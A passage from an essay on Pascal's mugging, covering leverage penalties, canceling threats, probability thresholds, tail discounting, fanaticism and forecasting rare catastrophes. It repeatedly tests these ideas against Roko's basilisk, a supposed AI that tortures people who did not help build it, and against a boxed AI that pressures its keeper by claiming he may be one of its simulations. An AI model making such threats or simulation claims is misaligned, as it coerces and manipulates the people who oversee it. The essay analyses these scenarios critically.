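1 / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000))

Pascal's expected gain from any single promise is then less than a millionth of a day. The mugger's boss now announces that for whatever x the mugger has in mind, 2^x other people are silently promising the same. Pascal had halved the probability with each extra day promised, but the number of people promising doubles with each extra day, which exactly offsets this. Each of the infinitely many possible values of x now adds almost the same small amount to his expected gain, so the total is infinite, even though he gives the boss's story only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion.

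Pascal can escape by adopting a credence that falls exponentially, but the mugger points out that Pascal is changing his beliefs just to keep his wallet. Yudkowsky proposes combining the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty, which makes the sums converge. Each penalty has some independent justification, but he isn't sure the combination makes sense as a description of any real world.

### What if the mugger has evidence?

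The main objection to the leverage penalty is that it can make someone ignore overwhelming evidence. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger asks for $5 to save a googolplex lives, and the listener refuses because the prior is one in a googolplex. The mugger then opens a gap in the sky and people scream in the street, but the listener still refuses. Overcoming that prior would take something like 10^100 bits of evidence, more than any human brain could receive, so hallucination would always be a more likely explanation.

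A few days later, a colleague shows the same person a simple theory of dark energy that fits all the telescope data. The theory implies that humanity's descendants could number a googolplex, so people alive today would have enormous influence over the future. For that reason, the person concludes that the theory must be false. This is a worse result than losing $5, because the person has used a rule meant for dealing with con men to settle a question in physics.

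Yudkowsky considers a reply based on ordinary updating. Suppose the burning sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if he isn't. The listener's credence rises from 1/N to about a billion divided by N. Multiplied by the N lives at stake, this gives

N × 1,000,000,000 / N = 1,000,000,000 lives

The listener should now pay, and N no longer affects the calculation. A mugger can strengthen his case by providing better evidence, but not by naming a bigger number. We would want someone to respond to a mugger this way, but Yudkowsky still finds it suspicious, because the listener pays while almost certain that the mugger is lying. The physicist would have a similar problem, acting on the new theory while almost sure it was false.

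If the sky opened, Yudkowsky would admit that his prior had been wrong. A person with good probability estimates would almost never see strong evidence for something they had given odds of one in 10^100, so seeing such evidence is a reason to question the original estimate. The mugger answers that if seeing the sky open would convince you, your credence must already be far higher than one in N, so you should pay now. Yudkowsky replies that the mugger has to actually open the sky. People can't foresee all the implications of their beliefs, so seeing an event that should never happen may give them a reason to rethink, but imagining it does not. He concedes that this is logically incoherent and calls the whole problem wide open.

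That seems a reasonable way for a person to behave, if not a satisfactory theory. It also fits the case of the basilisk, whose defenders have so far offered only imagined scenarios.

### A mugger who stays within the laws of physics

Yudkowsky's mugger claims to come from outside the universe, which makes him easy to laugh at. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, invents one who mostly relies on published estimates of humanity's future. In a pub, he tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. He says a brewery that also develops vaccines could stop the plague if it had another £2 for its electricity bill, and that Pascal's descendant can provide the money by buying him a pint.

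Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the story about the brewery a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion. But if humanity survives for as long as Earth remains habitable, about ten quadrillion people could still be born, so buying the pint would save ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 percent chance of dying out early anyway. This reduces the figure to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days at the mugger's estimate of 20,000 days per life. The mugger miscalculates this as 200 days, but Pascal still buys the pint.

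The basic claim that people today can affect an enormous future survives the leverage penalty, because the evidence that we live on Earth before most of that future is so strong. The penalty does cast doubt on whether this particular pint matters. Suppose people make a trillion small purchases while the vaccine is in doubt, and at most one of them could decide its fate. Without the mugger's tip, the chance that it is this pint would be at most one in a trillion. By putting the chance at one in a million, Pascal is letting the word of a stranger in a pub multiply it by a million. If he gave the tip no weight, the expected benefit would fall to about three minutes of life.

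Avoiding an expected loss of three minutes might not be worth a pint, but avoiding one of 2,000 days certainly would be. The decision depends on whether a ridiculous story has a probability of one in a trillion or one in a million, and most people don't know how to tell those apart.

### Small errors and vast stakes

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) asks what someone should do if they know they make such errors. In his sequel to Bostrom's story, a friend tells Pascal that he was wrong to trust his estimate of one in 10 quadrillion. If the true figure was 1,000 times lower, the mugger's offer was worth a tenth of a happy day instead of 100 happy days, and Pascal should have kept his wallet, which is worth one happy day.

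Estimates of a tiny probability can be too high on average even when they are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. If the true probability is 10^−15, for example, the average of 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 is about 3.7 × 10^−15, nearly four times the true value. This seems to be a good reason to scale down the expected value of any long shot.

Russell's simplest example shows a strange side effect of the correction. Half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^−20 chance, but Pascal can't tell which is which. The average is about 5 × 10^−17. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and promises just enough to make handing over the wallet look 50 percent better than keeping it.

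| Pascal's estimate | Days promised | Apparent value in days | Value using the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10^−20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.5 | About 7,500 |

Pascal should turn away the muggers who seem relatively honest and pay the ones who seem especially dishonest. If his estimate of a mugger's honesty is very low, it is probably too low, and the mugger has promised more to make up for it. Pascal objects that if his estimates are worthless, he should ignore them and use the average for every mugger. His friend replies that real people have some ability to judge honesty. In a more realistic model, Pascal's estimates carry some information, but he should still lower surprisingly high ones and raise surprisingly low ones.

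Allowing for error makes some muggings fail, but any such correction is finite, so the mugger can always overcome it by promising more. The correction is more useful when nobody is adjusting the offer to exploit you. Russell's example is a donor who must choose between bed nets, whose benefits are well understood, and a speculative project that might help far more people. The project's possible benefits don't grow when the donor becomes more cautious.

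### Do opposite threats cancel out?

Many people first reply that the mugger might just as well do the opposite of what he says and kill everyone if you do pay. This resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky's original post mentions a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. If that god is possible too, atheists also have a chance of an infinite reward, and the wager no longer favors belief.

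A commenter on the post doubted that the objection works even against the wager. If one choice at a gaming table wins you a lottery ticket and the other wins nothing, the existence of other tables with other rules doesn't make the first choice pointless. It would be pointless only if another table took away what this one gives, in exactly the same amount and with the same probability.

When the stakes are finite, we can calculate how exact the match has to be. Let *p* be the probability that paying the mugger saves N lives, and *q* the probability that paying him kills N people. The expected number of lives saved is

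N × (*p* − *q*)

If N is 10^100, a difference between *p* and *q* of only 10^−90 amounts to ten billion lives in expectation. The two probabilities would have to agree to around 100 decimal places for Pascal to safely ignore the mugger.

A single piece of evidence can make *p* and *q* unequal, and the mugger's threat is such evidence. He has said which act leads to which result, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Some commenters replied that someone who opens with an outrageous lie for profit is not a typical speaker. That may well be true, but his words would have to be no evidence at all, rather than weak evidence, for *p* and *q* to stay equal. Other commenters compared his threat to the possibility that typing "QWERTYUIOP" will somehow destroy a universe. The possibilities seem to cancel in that case because nobody has any reason to think typing it is more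 dangerous than not typing it, but Yudkowsky doubts that even they would balance exactly if someone worked out the probabilities.

Hiller and Hasan give the most careful defence of cancellation. In their dialogue, a stranger suggests that someone else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days precisely because he refused the mugger. This seems no less likely than the mugger's story. Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger's trick is to mention remote possibilities on one side of the choice but not the equally remote ones on the other. Pascal may ignore both sets as long as he has no reason to expect more from one than from the other.

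This doesn't permit Pascal to ignore every small risk. The mugger could knock him out at any moment in the next minute, and the chance that it happens in any particular quadrillionth of a second is tiny. But stepping back makes the attack less likely at all of those moments, and staying put has no comparable benefit, so he should step back.

Hiller and Hasan are right that it is an error to count only the possibilities someone has just mentioned. But having no reason to favor either side is different from knowing that the two are equal. The problem gets worse if, as they suggest, asking for the wallet is evidence that the mugger has no powers, because Pascal may then have slightly better prospects of endless bliss from refusing than from paying. He would keep his wallet, but his decision would still depend on a minute difference between two absurd possibilities.

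Balfour's mugger applies the same test to grocery shopping. Driving to one shop takes Pascal past an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that this shop has calming blue packaging and its rival has aggressive orange packaging, so keeping the blue shop in business might stop some future leader from starting a war in a fit of temper. The mugger points out that being able to invent a story for each shop does not make the stories equally probable. With all of humanity's future at stake, the slightest difference in probability outweighs the price of groceries. Hiller and Hasan reply that at least some of these risks are symmetrical, but they don't say how anyone could check.

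Cancellation is more useful against the basilisk, because the stakes are smaller. Suppose the torture would be a million times as bad as donating, and you think there is a one in 100,000 chance of an AI that tortures people who don't donate. The expected harm from not donating is then ten times as bad as donating, so donating is the better choice. But suppose you also think an AI that tortures people who do donate is 95 percent as likely. The difference between the two probabilities is one in 2 million, so the net expected harm from not donating is half as bad as donating, and keeping your money is the better choice.

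This works only if the second AI is nearly as likely as the first, and Roko's argument gives a motive only for the first. An AI that wants to exist has an obvious reason to reward its helpers and none to torture them. But people who would resist an AI that tortures them may build a rival, which might treat people who funded the first AI as collaborators. Nobody knows how these possibilities compare, but their probabilities don't need to match to 100 decimal places.

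## May a remote possibility be treated as if it could not happen?

Someone who can't show that opposite threats cancel out might leave a remote threat out of the calculation. People often do this with ordinary risks. Hardly anyone works out the chance of killing a pedestrian before driving to the shops.

Philosophers have proposed two kinds of rule for ignoring remote possibilities. One lets a person ignore anything sufficiently improbable, and the other lets them ignore anything sufficiently far-fetched, whatever its probability. Either could justify ignoring a mugger who claims magic powers. But probability thresholds cause trouble in ordinary gambles, and anyone who rejects fanaticism (the view that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff beats any certain modest one) has to accept something else that seems wrong. Rules about far-fetchedness do better, but they don't justify ignoring a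 machine that merely predicts people well.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In a 1714 letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero" (quoted in Beckstead and Thomas, 2023, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*). He was trying to solve a puzzle that philosophers now call the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected winnings (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8, and so on), so the total is infinite. Yet the player has a 75 percent chance of winning $4 or less, and few people would pay much to play.

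Bernoulli's rule makes the game worth a finite amount, but someone has to decide which probabilities are small enough to ignore. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) collects three answers. The last column of the table shows what the game is worth under each. Each possible number of flips that a player takes into account adds a dollar to the game's value.

| | Threshold | Where it comes from | Value of the game |
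|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | About $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The gap between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's | About $17 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | The chance of about 50 tails in a row | About $50 |

The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero no matter how much is at stake. Otherwise they may take gambles that will very probably leave them poor and close to death. Taking long shots might be worthwhile over millions of gambles, but a person has only one life in which to benefit from them.

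Nicholas Smith had made a weaker claim in 2014, that people may ignore small enough probabilities but don't have to. He argued that every practical rule needs some tolerance for error. A builder whose plan calls for a board 10.5 cm wide can use one that is a millimetre or two off. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, raises the worry that this argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Two millimetres don't matter because the same fittings still hold the board, and we would need a similar reason to think that a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster doesn't matter.

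Whether someone should pay a mugger can depend on the threshold. Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger's promise a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, which is below Monton's threshold, so he can keep his wallet. In Balfour's story, Pascal's descendant gives the tale of the plague and the brewery a probability of one in a quadrillion, which is just above the threshold, so he has to buy the pint. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an AI that tortures non-donors could ignore it under Buffon's threshold but not under Condorcet's.

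Monton thinks the threshold is subjective, within reason. A subjective threshold is a weak justification for ignoring anyone's threat, because a person who wants to keep their money can pick a higher one.

No threshold excludes every bad gamble while allowing every good one. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 still counts in full, and a large enough prize at those odds will beat any sure thing. It's hard to see why that gamble is more sensible than one just below the threshold. A mugger whose story clears the threshold can raise the stakes as much as he likes.

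### A lottery in which nothing can happen

Suppose you hold one ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets, each of which pays a different prize, from $1 to $10,000. You ignore any outcome with a probability below 1 in 1,000. Each prize has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so you ignore all of them. You are certain to win something, but you have no outcomes left to calculate your ticket's value from. If you sort the same prizes into ten bands of 1,000, each band has a 1 in 10 chance and you ignore nothing, even though the lottery hasn't changed.

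Kosonen considers counting two outcomes as one whenever the person is indifferent between them. This helps in a lottery where many tickets pay the same amount, but not here, where every prize has a different value. You could also lower your probability threshold until some outcomes are above it. But that fails if an ideally sharp dart lands on a board where every point pays a different prize, because the probability of hitting any particular point is zero.

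The problem can also affect everyday decisions. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith wonders whether to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls, and the asbestos is blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half. If he ignores only risks with a probability below 1 in 15,000, he can't ignore the risk of releasing asbestos. But if he considers the two colours separately, each risk has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so he can ignore both and start drilling.

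You could dismiss the basilisk in the same way. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that some future AI will punish you for not helping to create it. That is above Buffon's threshold, so you can't ignore it. If you then list three companies that are equally likely to build the AI, each possibility has a probability of 1 in 15,000, and you can ignore all three, even though your total risk is still 1 in 5,000.

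Small chances can also add up across people. In an example that Rethink Priorities discusses, an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and a billion people can each do something that has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent if they all act, but nobody acts if everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million.

This is a serious objection to a general rule of ignoring remote possibilities, but a weaker objection to ignoring a mugger who claims magic powers. Either he has them or he doesn't, so his story becomes no more likely when he tells it to a billion people. The same is true of the basilisk, at least if it is a single AI that would treat everybody alike.

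### Cutting off the extremes

Kosonen discusses a better version of the rule, called tail discounting, as do Beckstead and Thomas. You line up the possible outcomes of a gamble from worst to best, cut off both ends, and take the expected value of what remains. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, you remove the bottom and top thousandths of the probability. In the lottery, you drop the ten smallest prizes and the ten largest, and the other 9,980 average $5,000.50. The result no longer depends on whether you consider the prizes one by one or in bands.

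Tail discounting still uses the extremes to break ties, so you would prefer a free ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a prize to nothing. A simple threshold would make you indifferent between the two.

Tail discounting usually removes both a promise of a quadrillion happy days and a threat of mass death, because the promise usually falls at the top end of the line of outcomes and the threat at the bottom. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either leads to fanatical verdicts of its own or makes a person's preferences circular.

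These two offers show how tail discounting can be fanatical:

| Probability | Offer X | Offer Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^30 happy days | 10^30 happy days |
| 1 in a quadrillion | 10^20 happy days | 100 happy days |
| Everything else | Nothing | 100 happy days |

With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, you cut off the top row of both offers. The rest of X is worth about 100,000 days (10^20 × 10^−15) and the rest of Y is worth 100, so you choose X. You give up an almost certain 100 days for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of 10^20 days. If the offers had no top row, the 10^20 days would be the best outcome in X, so you would cut it off and choose Y.

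Kosonen makes a similar point about Pascal's mugging. Under tail discounting, Pascal should pay the mugger if he already has more than a negligible chance of an outcome at least as good as the one the mugger offers. A rule meant to prevent such muggings would therefore give little protection to a person who takes heaven and hell seriously.

To see how preferences can become circular, suppose you compare options two at a time and ignore any difference that has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising. You have three options:

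- Do nothing.
- Accept $1 and a 0.6 in 1,000 chance of an accident that costs you $1 million.
- Accept $2 and two such chances, from two different accidents.

You prefer $1 to doing nothing, because you ignore the accident. You prefer $2 to $1, because the extra dollar adds only one more accident, which you also ignore. But you prefer doing nothing to $2, because the combined chance of an accident is 1.2 in 1,000, which is too large to ignore, and the expected cost is $1,200. Whichever option you hold, you would pay a few cents to swap it for the one you prefer, so somebody could keep charging you until you ran out of money.

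Tail discounting avoids this circle, but Kosonen finds another way to take money from people who use it. Nobody sensible would accept a coin toss that either wins $1 or loses $1 million. But consider a bigger gamble that has a 2 percent chance of leading to the toss and otherwise pays $1. The chance of losing the million is now only 1 percent, so someone whose threshold is 1 percent ignores that loss and prefers this gamble to a similar one that pays nothing in place of the toss.

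They also know that if they ever faced the toss, they would want to back out. So they will pay a fee in advance to make backing out impossible, even though they could have the same gamble for free by not backing out. A threshold of 1 percent is unusually high, but the method works with any threshold. Someone can get them to ignore any loss, however terrible, by making it depend on an event that is unlikely enough.

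### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that any rule, however clever, will have some flaw. In their example, God offers a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, which seems well worth the tiny risk. The devil keeps making offers, each time multiplying the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

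| Trades made | Years of life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.67% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade seems to be an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the person has swapped a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how good gambles are must have at least one of these features:

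- It is reckless. For any sure thing, some prize is large enough to make an arbitrarily small chance of it better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- It is timid. At some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- It is intransitive. One gamble can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

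Anyone who ignores probabilities below a threshold is timid, and very abruptly so. The effect is worst for threats. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a 1 in 1,001 chance of a lifetime of torture counts as no worse than a 1 in 999 chance of a mild headache. Anyone who uses the threshold to ignore the basilisk has to accept this comparison, which Beckstead and Thomas think is indefensible.

Recklessness also has odd consequences. A reckless person can value a game like the St. Petersburg one above every prize it offers, if it pays in something they value without limit, such as years of happy life. Whatever they won, they would rather give it back and play again, and they know this before they start. Given very weak further assumptions, they must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any guaranteed finite one, as in Pascal's original wager.

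A person who gives up transitivity could end up paying for endless swaps, as in the example of the two accidents. Beckstead and Thomas don't examine this option in depth, though they note that their argument could count in its favour.

### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers conclude that we should accept fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a choice between saving one life for certain and funding speculative research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research. Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson argues that rejecting every verdict of this kind is worse.

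People who treat a remote possibility as if it could not happen must either give up transitivity or deny that a much bigger payoff can make up for a slightly lower probability, as in the devil's trades. They must also either judge gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide their judgments. What they ought to do will depend on their beliefs about distant events they can't affect. And they may have to make judgments they know they would reverse if they learned more.

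Beckstead and Thomas imagine that we could greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. If good things count for less once the world already contains a lot of them, the value of helping these people could depend on how well life went in remote galaxies long ago. This point about distant events is perhaps the strangest, because we don't normally consider the history of other galaxies when deciding whether to help the poor.

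Barrett replies in *In Defence of Moderation* that resistance to fanaticism grows stronger the more we reflect, and isn't just a first impression caused by our difficulty with small probabilities.

Christian Tarsney (2023) shows in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism without giving up one of three very plausible principles: preferences never form a cycle, getting a better outcome for sure beats getting a worse one for sure, and for any outcome there could be a better one and a worse one. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends the view that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite. This view is reasonable, given that every position has a bad consequence. It would mean that a person who dismisses a tiny chance of torture need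 not be making a mistake.

Even fanatics don't have to pay every mugger. Fanaticism implies only that, for any fixed probability of getting a prize, some prize would be large enough to justify paying. But as the mugger promises more, a fanatic's credence that he will deliver may fall faster than the promised prize grows.

A limit on how much any outcome can matter, which philosophers call bounded utility, would also stop the mugger. If nothing can be more than a million times as bad for you as giving up your disposable income, you can refuse to hand it over whenever the threat has a probability below one in a million, however many years of torture it involves. A threat with a probability of 1 in 100,000 could still justify handing it over. The limit also has odd implications for benefits. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone for whom 10 billion happy years are already very close to the limit.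 Offered a coin toss, this person would prefer 10 billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails to 10^80 happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. For harms, the limit implies that further years of suffering eventually hardly matter, which Beckstead and Thomas find even less plausible.

### Ignoring what would need a special explanation

Another kind of rule depends on how strange an event would be, rather than how improbable it is. Martin Smith motivates it by comparing two ways of getting painkillers for a friend. Many people would drive to a pharmacy without weighing the small risk of a fatal accident. Now suppose they could get the painkillers only by picking a revolver at random from a huge collection, pointing it at an innocent person and pulling the trigger. Only one chamber of one revolver in the collection holds a bullet. With enough revolvers,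 the shooting is less likely to kill anyone than the drive is, so if the risk from the drive falls below a threshold for being ignored, the risk from the shooting does too. Smith thinks nobody could ignore the possibility of a death in the shooting, however many revolvers there were.

He traces the difference to what is normal. If your opponent at poker beats your three of a kind, you have been unlucky, but there is nothing to explain. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, something must have happened, such as a breakdown or a diversion. A fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy is like the late bus, because the brakes must have failed or someone must have run into the road. The bullet is like the poker hand, because it had to be in some chamber and could just as easily be in this one.

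Smith gives each possibility a degree of abnormality, which is 0 for a perfectly normal event and rises with the amount of explanation the event would need. A person may ignore anything above some cut-off and weighs the rest by ordinary probability. "Either A or B" is as abnormal as the more normal of the two. So if releasing asbestos is normal enough to matter, at least one of releasing blue asbestos and releasing brown asbestos must be too, and Smith can't justify going ahead with his painting by listing the colours separately. In a lottery, some ticket has to win and each is as normal a winner as the others, so every ticket has a degree of 0 and nobody may ignore any of them.

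Smith also meets a mugger, who says he has the authority to order a nuclear strike and will do so unless he gets Smith's wallet. If the probability that he is telling the truth is one in a billion and the war would kill several billion people, refusing leads to several deaths in expectation. But it would take a remarkable explanation for a man with that authority to be robbing people for their wallets, so Smith may ignore him.

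The rule has a problem that Smith leaves open. Suppose 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will fall if any one of them fails. Each support has passed its tests, so any failure would be abnormal. A collapse would be only as abnormal as the least abnormal of the 20 failures, so the rule lets a person ignore it and move in. But if each support has an independent 5 percent chance of failing, the roof has a 64 percent chance of falling.

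### Snow in Los Angeles

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers. A shifty man offers to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension, in exchange for your pocket change. A warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children promises that, for the same price, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Even if both offers had the same expected value, Kaczmarek would turn down the man's and accept the warlord's, and thinks many people would do the same.

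Snow in Los Angeles and a working interdimensional magic spell are both extremely unlikely, so no probability threshold explains why we treat them differently. The difference is that snow fits our picture of the world, since cold snaps happen even in southern California, while if the spell worked, we would have to scrap our best understanding of nature.

Kaczmarek first suggests that people may ignore any possibility that would force a large enough change in their picture of the world. This fails when they are unsure which picture is right. Suppose physicists are evenly split between two theories of quantum gravity, and you have built a device that will destroy the world if one theory is true and do nothing if the other is. Each theory looks absurd if you assume the other, but it would be crazy to switch the device on. So Kaczmarek counts an event as outlandish only if you hardly believe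 any model of the world in which it happens and you give those models a tiny total probability. People may ignore outlandish possibilities, but they don't have to.

This brings back a kind of threshold, because someone has to decide how small a share counts as tiny. But it is less arbitrary than Buffon's or Monton's, since it applies to whole pictures of the world and not to each possible outcome within them. It also handles evidence better than a prior that falls as the stakes rise. If the magician tore open the sky, people would give more credence to a world with magic in it, and they could no longer call his offer outlandish.

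Kaczmarek suspects that Martin Smith would disagree about the snow. Snow in Los Angeles is abnormal and would need explanation, so Smith's rule may allow people to ignore the warlord's offer and leave the children without medicine. Here Kaczmarek's principle seems better, though it only stops a swindler from making up for an unbelievable story by promising more. Kaczmarek admits that it doesn't protect anyone from ordinary lies, and the warlord may well pour the medicine into the sea whether or not it snows.

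### Rounding down

Rethink Priorities defends ignoring small probabilities by arguing that people often don't know what those probabilities are. In a well-run casino, a roulette player knows that the ball has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on 12. In an unfamiliar casino, the player may also suspect that the wheel is rigged, and has to estimate how likely that is. Rethink Priorities finds it harder to justify ignoring a known chance, however small, than ignoring a tiny credence that only reflects ignorance of how the world works.

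The evidence about a remote event may be too coarse to distinguish a probability of zero from one in 900 million, just as a ruler with only centimetre marks can't reliably distinguish 10.4 cm from 10.6 cm. Treating the probability as zero then fits the evidence as well as any other figure in that range. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, because it lies where the evidence can no longer separate a probability from zero. It also removes the suspicion that the principles of rational choice change suddenly at some number, since the principles stay the same and people only lose the ability to apply them.

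Monton gives an example of what goes wrong if we don't round tiny probabilities down to zero. A mugger promises you $1 billion for your wallet, but you realize that if you refuse, a second mugger might promise $2 billion. To decide whether to hand over your wallet, you would have to compare two probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can do.

Rethink Priorities doesn't recommend always rounding a remote possibility down to zero. If a missile has between no chance and a one in 900 million chance of stopping an asteroid, ignoring that chance seems reckless, because wasting a missile is much less bad than human extinction. Rounding down is more reasonable when several remote possibilities point toward different actions, so that a mistake could be equally bad whichever way a person rounds.

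### Which rules dismiss the basilisk?

None of these rules justifies dismissing prediction itself. In Newcomb's problem, Nozick asks his readers to be confident in the predictor, so accurate prediction isn't a remote possibility there. Researchers have predicted around 70 percent of people's choices in small studies, and a machine that did much better would break no known law of nature.

The magic powers of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's muggers are clearly outlandish. Balfour's mugger is harder to call outlandish, since plagues, vaccines and unpaid electricity bills all fit our picture of the world. Kaczmarek replies that a mugger who begins with a mundane story will eventually have to claim more influence than any one person can realistically have. But Balfour's mugger gets his vast stakes from published estimates of humanity's future, so he may never need to make such a claim. Martin Smith's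 rule deals with him more easily, because it would take a great deal of explaining for humanity's survival to depend on £2 and a pint.

The basilisk requires several things to be true at once, and their degrees of abnormality add up. Suppose the cut-off is 3. That someone builds a superintelligent AI might have a degree of 1. That it knows enough about people from an earlier time to tell what they foresaw might add 1, and that it tortures them over choices it can no longer change might add 2. The total is then 4, so a person may ignore the whole story. These figures are invented, and someone who expects AIs to choose whole policies would give the last step a lower degree. Still, listing more AIs that might do the same thing doesn't lower the total, whereas under a probability threshold each extra AI brings the combined probability closer to the threshold. The danger, as in the roof example,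 is that if there were a great many such AIs, the chance that at least one of them punishes people could be substantial, and Smith's rule would still allow people to ignore it.

Kaczmarek's principle gives a less certain answer. Discovering an AI that tortured people for not helping to create it would be horrifying, but it would not force us to revise physics, only our view of how such an AI reasons and of whether anyone today could tell its threat from a bluff. A person who gives very little credence to any picture of the world in which such a threat works may call the basilisk outlandish. People who have studied acausal reasoning and find it persuasive are the most likely to worry about the basilisk, but they may not be able to call it outlandish, so the principle helps them least.

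The case for ignoring outlandish possibilities works better against the boxed AI that tells its keeper "you may already be one of my simulations". Kaczmarek counts the possibility of being a brain in a vat as outlandish, even if it breaks no law of nature, because most of what a person believes about their own life would be false. The keeper can say the same about being a simulation. But if the AI could show that it was running billions of copies of its keeper, the keeper would have to give the possibility more credence and could no longer ignore it.

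## Can anyone put a reliable probability on such a scenario?

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of such a scenario. Rules for handling small probabilities help only if a person can tell roughly how small a probability is, and people's estimates of unlikely catastrophes depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 fell from 5 percent to one in 15 million when researchers asked the same people in a different way.

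People can have a reason to discount the mugger and the basilisk without using decision theory, because any probability for such a story is a guess, and it would be strange to give up your income because of a guess. But "one in a trillion" is a guess too, so someone who distrusts the numbers can't also be nearly certain that the threat is empty.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Weather forecasters are good at their job partly because they find out the next day whether it rained. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A 70 percent forecast of rain gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. After a few hundred forecasts, the average penalties give a fair idea of which forecasters are better.

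Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't work for very rare events. If the true probability of a disaster is one in a million, someone who says one in 1,000 is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but their squared-error penalty when nothing happens is only 0.000001. We would need about 3,000 similar, independent questions, with no disaster in any of them, to be 95 percent confident that one in 1,000 was too high. To confirm in the same way that the chance is no higher than one in a million, we would need about 3 million.

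Extinction is even harder to forecast reliably, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* relays a comment that some users of the forecasting site Metaculus have joked about betting low on extinction questions for this reason. The strategy makes sense, because someone who believes there is a 10 percent chance of extinction will receive a score only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of zero scores best.

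*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments as a poor fit for such risks, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find near-term events that are informative about distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on these risks in 2022, with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants could earn rewards for persuasive arguments, for predicting intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, and for guessing what other participants would say. Rewarding those guesses can reward people for making the same mistake as everyone else.

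In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that experts on AI put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. Four months of argument moved neither side much. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This may be because people look for confirmation of their views when events won't soon prove them wrong. The pattern could also arise without bias, because slow and explosive progress look much the same at the beginning.

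By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risks. We therefore can't use that accuracy to decide whose extinction forecasts to trust.

AI may not help much yet with estimating this probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still don't know how well this skill carries over to other kinds. About a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The basilisk raises a conditional question, because the listener needs to know how much more likely punishment is if they don't help than if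 they do.

### Percentages and odds

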